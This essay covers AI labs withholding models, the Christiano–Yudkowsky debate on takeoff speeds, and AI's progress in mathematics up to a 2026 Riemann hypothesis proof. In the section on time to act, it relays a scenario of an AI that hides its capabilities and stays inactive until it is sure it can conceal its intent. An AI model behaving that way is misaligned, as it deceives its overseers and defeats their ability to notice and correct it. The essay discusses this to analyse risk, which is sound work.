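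The company waits until its technology reaches one of two thresholds, then makes the corresponding change all at once. It also controls how often it publishes results. Near a major decision, one noisy result could mislead customers, so the company announces a quiet period in advance and publishes nothing during it. Because customers expect the silence, they don't infer anything from it.

Buhai predicts that companies will publish fewer results just before a major release, and that those results will vary less. Following the release, performance should jump to one level after a patch and to another after a pivot, rather than climb steadily. He also predicts that a company's debts will have little effect on when it releases patches. These predictions are plausible, but Buhai does not test them. He proposes doing so with release notes, published evaluations and safety reports.

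Mythos Preview only partly fits Buhai's predictions. Anthropic had not announced the model before a leak revealed it in March, and its abilities were a visible jump over earlier models. But Buhai also expects companies to publish little before a major release, and in April Anthropic published a report of more than 240 pages on the model while selling it only to selected partners.

### What outsiders see

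Holding models back can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a company's best internal model doubles its time horizon every 4.3 months, the rate METR estimates. If the company released a new model every month, each would have a time horizon about 17% longer than the last. If it released nothing for four months and then released its newest model, the public would see a single jump of 91%, even though the pace of progress inside the company had not changed.

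The jump comes from a change in the delay before release. If a company always waited four months, the public would see the same smooth progress, four months late. Outsiders should therefore expect jumps when a company skips several versions or ends a pause, such as the one Anthropic announced in November.

Anthropic's models were also improving faster by the time of Mythos Preview. The company combined hundreds of tests into one score and found that its models had recently improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it divided the two periods. It attributes the speedup to discoveries by its human researchers, but says it cannot publish the details. Six weeks of internal use alone could not have produced such a large jump.

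Companies can keep releasing other models while they hold back the most dangerous one. Anthropic began selling Opus 4.8 in late May, while Mythos Preview was still restricted, and Opus 4.8 was the company's most capable public model until Fable 5 came out. Such releases partly close the gap between what a company has and what it sells to everyone.

If a company holds back a model and nothing is released in its place, the first version the public can use may be very good. Its quality would be little evidence of how poor the technology was when the company's own staff first got it to work. Outsiders who judge only by what is on sale will think the technology arrived later and in better condition than it did. Published tests of unreleased models, such as Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, can correct part of this error, but no company has to describe everything it has.

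After Amodei called for AI development to slow in September 2026, Elon Musk replied that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If companies do this while research continues, the gap between internal and public models will grow, and products will become a worse guide to what AI can do.

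### How long rivals allow a company to wait

Competition limits how long a company can hold back a working model. If it withholds its best model for a year, customers may be able to buy or download an equally good one elsewhere. The downloadable ones are called open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model and nobody can withdraw it.

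Commey reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the best open-weight models in July 2026 to be as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If open-weight models stay that few months behind, withholding a model much longer than half a year will do little to keep its abilities from capable attackers.

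But not everyone can run a model whose weights have been published. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, eleven days after announcing it, and recommended running it on at least 64 specialised chips. A criminal gang might be able to rent these chips more easily than a small hospital could.

The gap of four to seven months is also measured from a closed model's release, so it doesn't include any time the company had the model before then. Holding models back may also slow followers, if they learn partly from the leader's products. Competitors need access to a model to train their own models on its answers, and Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts to do this with Claude.

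Rivals can also choose to wait. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that OpenAI gives only vetted users unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported Amodei's call to slow down. If the leading companies all hold back, each loses less by waiting. But each would also gain more by being the first to stop waiting, and a company that publishes open weights could end the arrangement.

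## Whether a weak version will come before very capable AI

If first versions are usually poor, someone will probably build a weaker AI before anyone builds one that could transform or endanger the world, which would probably give everyone else some time to prepare. Christiano (2018) made this case in *Takeoff speeds*. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to transforming the world.

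Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the dispute as continuing a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades. Christiano has since taken over Hanson's side.

### Christiano's argument

For any AI capable enough to transform the world, a slightly worse one is easier to build. The worse one would also be valuable, so people will be trying to build it, and somebody will finish it first. It will have almost as large an effect, so it will already have changed the world by the time the better one arrives. The same reasoning applies to each earlier version, so progress looks gradual at every level of capability.

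Christiano also made this argument in terms of money. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone would have had good reason to raise half as much, train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and earn enormous profits for six months.

The first part of this resembles the threshold argument for why a first success is usually narrow. Most of the dispute is about the extra assumption that a slightly worse AI has almost as large an effect.

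In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says the argument has a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than 23 years, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than the growth people are used to.

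One of his historical examples is the automobile. He thinks there were many poor automobiles well before there were good ones, and that they replaced horses slowly, though he admits he doesn't know the case well. American sales figures fit this account, since sales stayed tiny for the first 19 years. But a critic drew the opposite lesson, arguing that the poor automobiles had so little effect that an investor in horses could ignore them until they were suddenly good enough. The sales figures are compatible with both readings, because the slow start gave the investor plenty of time to react but little reason to.

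### Why a weaker version might not matter

Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay line by line in September 2021 and then argued with him directly. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepts that historians will always be able to find some weaker precursor, but objects that it may have had hardly any effect. He argues that a precursor can contain 95% of a technology's ideas and have much less than 10% of its impact. For example, nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had nearly all of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed.

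His favourite example is the chimpanzee. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but they have made no progress towards reaching the Moon. Christiano considers this the best argument for a fast takeoff, but still a weak one. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas developers will be trying to make every AI as useful as possible.

Yudkowsky replied that the jump happened anyway. A fairly small genetic change produced a mind that could handle a huge range of new problems, so designs like that must exist, and AI developers might find one. This seems right, but it doesn't show that they will find one before building many useful things with less general methods. Yudkowsky himself said that current AI training probably follows a somewhat more gradual path than evolution did.

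A weak version may also attract little money. If an AI can design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, it saves little time overall, because getting permission to sell the vaccine takes years. A company might therefore spend modestly until its board sees one exciting result and invests $100 million, and then make several years' progress at once. Yudkowsky's example was AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that broke the earlier trend in how well computers played the board game Go. He said it added only a little to existing AI technology.

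Christiano agreed that a field can improve suddenly when it passes from lone programmers to a large laboratory. He expected such jumps to stop once companies had invested enough to find the easy improvements. Investment has so far grown as he expected. In 2021 he estimated that about $10 billion a year was spent on AI research, and Microsoft alone later promised OpenAI up to $10 billion, even though ChatGPT made mistakes.

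### Thresholds and feedback

Yudkowsky's most serious objection is about thresholds. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons is *k* times as large as the one before. If a reactor starts with a million neutrons and gets none from outside, then after 10,000 generations it has about 45 neutrons if *k* is 0.999 and about 22 billion if *k* is 1.001. A reactor that was almost critical did exist before the first critical one, but only about an hour earlier.

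AI that improves AI might behave in the same way. The process dies out if each improvement leads to less than one further improvement, but sustains itself above that threshold. A design just below the threshold would look nearly identical to one just above it.

Christiano answered that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is excellent at it. If the final system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month, and would therefore have done it first. He expects AI to begin by doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research. The next doubling might then take six months, and the one after that three.

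If the first doubling took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before, all of them together would take 12 months. A shortage of chips or electricity would presumably interrupt this, but progress can be smooth and still leave very little time. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a more detailed forecast of this kind by the researcher Tom Davidson. He predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expects AI well beyond human ability within another year.

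### Korzekwa's forecast

Korzekwa ends his essay by outlining how AI would progress if it followed the historical patterns he describes. The first AI with some major new ability would have little practical use, and its successors would improve very quickly. He allows that a very large state effort could be an exception and, like the atomic bomb project, produce something strong at the first attempt.

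A weak early version is less reassuring than the one Christiano describes. He argues that the last AI before the very capable one will have almost as much effect as its successor, so nobody could miss it. Only people who are watching closely and expect improvement would see a nearly useless version as a warning, and rapid improvement leaves them less time.

A discussion below Korzekwa's essay suggests that AI might be another exception, like very large ships or buildings, which are mostly enlarged versions of things people already know how to make. The heights of the tallest buildings tracked the available technology very poorly because, for long periods, nobody wanted to pay for a taller one. If the same happened with AI, the first attempt at a much larger system could skip several levels of ability at once. The reply was that the abilities people worry about are much more valuable than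 a tall building, so somebody would probably pay for them sooner. However, penicillin also went undeveloped for years despite its value.

### From a weak version to time to act

People often fail to distinguish between a weak version existing, anyone noticing it, and there being time to act on it. Suppose people recognise what a weak version means in month *n*, the strong version arrives in month *s*, and an effective response takes *r* months. There is enough time only if *s* − *n* is greater than *r*. Christiano's argument is mainly about when the weak version appears, which is the earliest possible *n*.

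Even if everyone can see the weak version, people may overlook its importance because they have good reasons to think it unimportant. They could also overlook it because the AI hides what it can do. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that could conceal only 95% of what its actions mean, so it expects to be caught and does nothing suspicious. A slightly better AI is confident of concealing everything, so it acts. Its behaviour changes suddenly even though its ability has grown smoothly. An AI's operators may also keep quiet about what it can do, and companies already hold back some models that outsiders know little about.

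People may also notice and respond badly. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* points out that as AI becomes plainly better than people in many fields, people might become more careful or leave decisions to it. Yudkowsky's example of a poor response is Covid. It came in fairly predictable waves, but governments still left regulators to work at their usual pace and did not hurry to build more vaccine factories.

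### From olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is a good place to test this because proofs can be checked, results have dates, and several people wrote down forecasts.

In early 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* recorded a disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky about whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the most prestigious mathematics competition for school students. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano said that a gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%.

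In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. But Willison quotes the company as saying that people had first translated the problems into formal language and that some solutions took up to three days. A year later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five problems within the normal time limit and reached the standard for gold. Yudkowsky had won, and according to a comment on the post, Christiano confirmed the result.

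However, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals were only a small advance. A coach of the American team had rated each problem's difficulty. The models solved the five problems rated between 5 and 25 but failed the one rated 50. Google's system had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and another of its models had solved one rated 30 in May 2025. So observers learned less from the event that both men had chosen as a signal than from some less publicized earlier results. Christiano had also said in advance that he would change his mind less if the hardest problems remained unsolved.

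The next signal, in October 2025, was false. An OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős problems, had missed. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, thought at the time that AI was most useful for speeding up tedious work.

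A genuine result followed within weeks. *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案！* (2025), an article in the Taiwanese science magazine 科學人, reports that Harmonic's AI system Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124 without help, after the problem had been open for almost 30 years. Bloom called the solution fairly easy and short, and Tao described such results as the lowest-hanging fruit. The magazine's December issue had just published an essay by the mathematician Emily Riehl, who wrote that AI had a long way to go before it could attempt the problems she studied.

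In April 2026 Bloom published a list of his ten favourite Erdős problems, partly to show that not all Erdős problems are trivial. The list included the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A month later an OpenAI model disproved it, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. The model applied tools from number theory to this geometry problem, an approach experts had thought far-fetched. But Ars Technica (2026) described the result as the next step in a steady progression, because the model had combined existing ideas rather than inventing a new technique.

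Results then came much faster. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. It is one of seven Millennium problems, each with a $1 million prize offered by the Clay Mathematics Institute since 2000. On 6 October the company announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the famous Riemann hypothesis. On 18 October its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, the idea that waves cannot stay extremely focused for long. RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) reports that OpenAI had a computer-checked version of that proof by the next day.

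On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with Claude on the proof, which was 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Independent groups confirmed it the next day.

| Earlier result | Date | Time before the Riemann proof | A reason to discount it |
|---|---|---|---|
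| Silver-medal standard at the olympiad | July 2024 | 28 months | People translated the problems, and some took days |
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad | July 2025 | 16 months | School competition, hardest problem unsolved |
| Erdős problem 124 | November 2025 | 12 months | Short and fairly easy |
| Unit distance disproof | May 2026 | 6 months | No new techniques |
| Navier–Stokes problem | 8 September 2026 | 10 weeks | Mathematicians were already close |
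| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | 6 October 2026 | 6 weeks | Weaker statement, many familiar ideas |
| Local smoothing conjecture | 18 October 2026 | 5 weeks | People had proved related and partial results |

### Whether anyone was warned

Mathematicians noticed the weaker versions, but most people still did not expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for many years. The blogger Zvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July 2026, and in 2035 just before the announcement. Many of them rarely update their forecasts, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than those dates. Tao suggested "maybe 2050" ten days after the quasi-Riemann result and only 35 days before the announcement.

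Professional forecasters did a little better. A group of them gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, so the forecast was not a serious failure.

A few people did expect it. In December 2024, one man bet $200 at even odds that somebody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026. In July 2026, a writer using the name Myk predicted the proof for 21 November, the day the checkers certified it. But he made the prediction in a story in which Gödel's theorem is overturned the following February, so getting the date right was probably luck.

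People had sensible reasons to discount each result, but anyone who kept finding a new one every few months should have begun to distrust those reasons. Olympiad problems are designed to have short solutions. The first Erdős problems were among the easiest. Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist, told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone had agreed Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved.

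A smooth trend would not have helped much either. In July 2025, an OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* said that models had progressed from problems that take top humans 0.1 minutes to ones that take 1, then 10, then 100. If that figure had kept doubling every 4.3 months, METR's rate for software tasks, it would have reached about 22 hours by November 2026. Nobody expected a top mathematician to solve the Riemann hypothesis in 22 hours. Human working time is probably a poor measure of how hard a research problem is, because many people fail for decades and then one combination of ideas may succeed.

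The more convincing warnings left less time. The olympiad results came more than a year before the full proof but were weak evidence about research. The quasi-Riemann result, on nearly the same subject as the proof, came six weeks before it. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating called that result a "colossal shock" and said the full proof was several orders of magnitude more shocking.

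A weaker success can also lead to a stronger one sooner. Alpöge's timeline of his project begins with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October and ends with a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis on 16 November. News of Maiman's ruby laser helped other laboratories in much the same way.

Some responses were quick. Twenty-five Fields medallists published a protest three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, and OpenAI set up an advisory group of mathematicians ten days after that, though it said the group would have no say in how fast the company worked on mathematics. The Clay Institute was slower. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president told the BBC its prize rules dated from a "pre-AI era". The institute had not decided whether to pay Alpöge, although an AI had solved another of its prize problems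 ten weeks earlier. A late prize decision puts nobody in danger, but a late safety law could, and a government might need much longer than ten weeks to write one.

### What would favour each side

Progress in mathematics supports Christiano's view that weaker versions come first, and gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that they matter little. Models that could win olympiad medals in 2025 contributed little to research, and within about sixteen months their successors had solved two Millennium problems. Christiano had said in 2022 that jumps in theorem proving would not count heavily against him, because few people had invested in it. That was a fair exception to make in advance, but it applies much less to 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for the same results. However, these problems have no common scale of difficulty, so nobody can show that ability jumped. OpenAI also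 released 706 results at once in October, which would make even steady progress look sudden.

Mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check a proof. Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including making better AI. He compares the proof to a company's announcement that it has a million tons of partly enriched uranium. He thereby concedes that something weaker comes first, but disputes how long it lasts. Understanding AI raises the possibility that AI could instead solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A leap in other testable skills in the next year or so would favour Yudkowsky, while improvement field by field, at different speeds, would favour Christiano.

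Economic changes are another test. Christiano argued that if an AI able to end the world could come out of nowhere, then so could products that earn $100 billion a year, so several such surprises would count against his view. He also said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky said that if AI clearly caused the world economy to grow by 10% in a year, he would accept this as the beginning of what Christiano predicted.

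Steady progress is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he expects the economy to look normal until very late. In 2021 Christiano predicted that OpenAI's code-writing model, Codex, would earn less than $10 million a year at first and then double its revenue every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. A forecast this broad is hard to prove wrong, but it also earns him little credit if something dramatic happens.

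The olympiad bet shows how slowly such evidence adds up. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a 16% probability and Christiano had given it 8%, so the result was worth log₂(16/8), or one bit of evidence, in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bits. He would have needed almost eight such results to offset the one bit he lost.

How quickly AI speeds up AI research would be more informative than another famous theorem. Suppose a company finds that AI has doubled the speed of its research. If the next doubling takes most of a year, governments and other companies will have some time to respond. If it takes a few weeks, people outside the company will hardly be able to tell Christiano's smooth acceleration from Yudkowsky's explosion.
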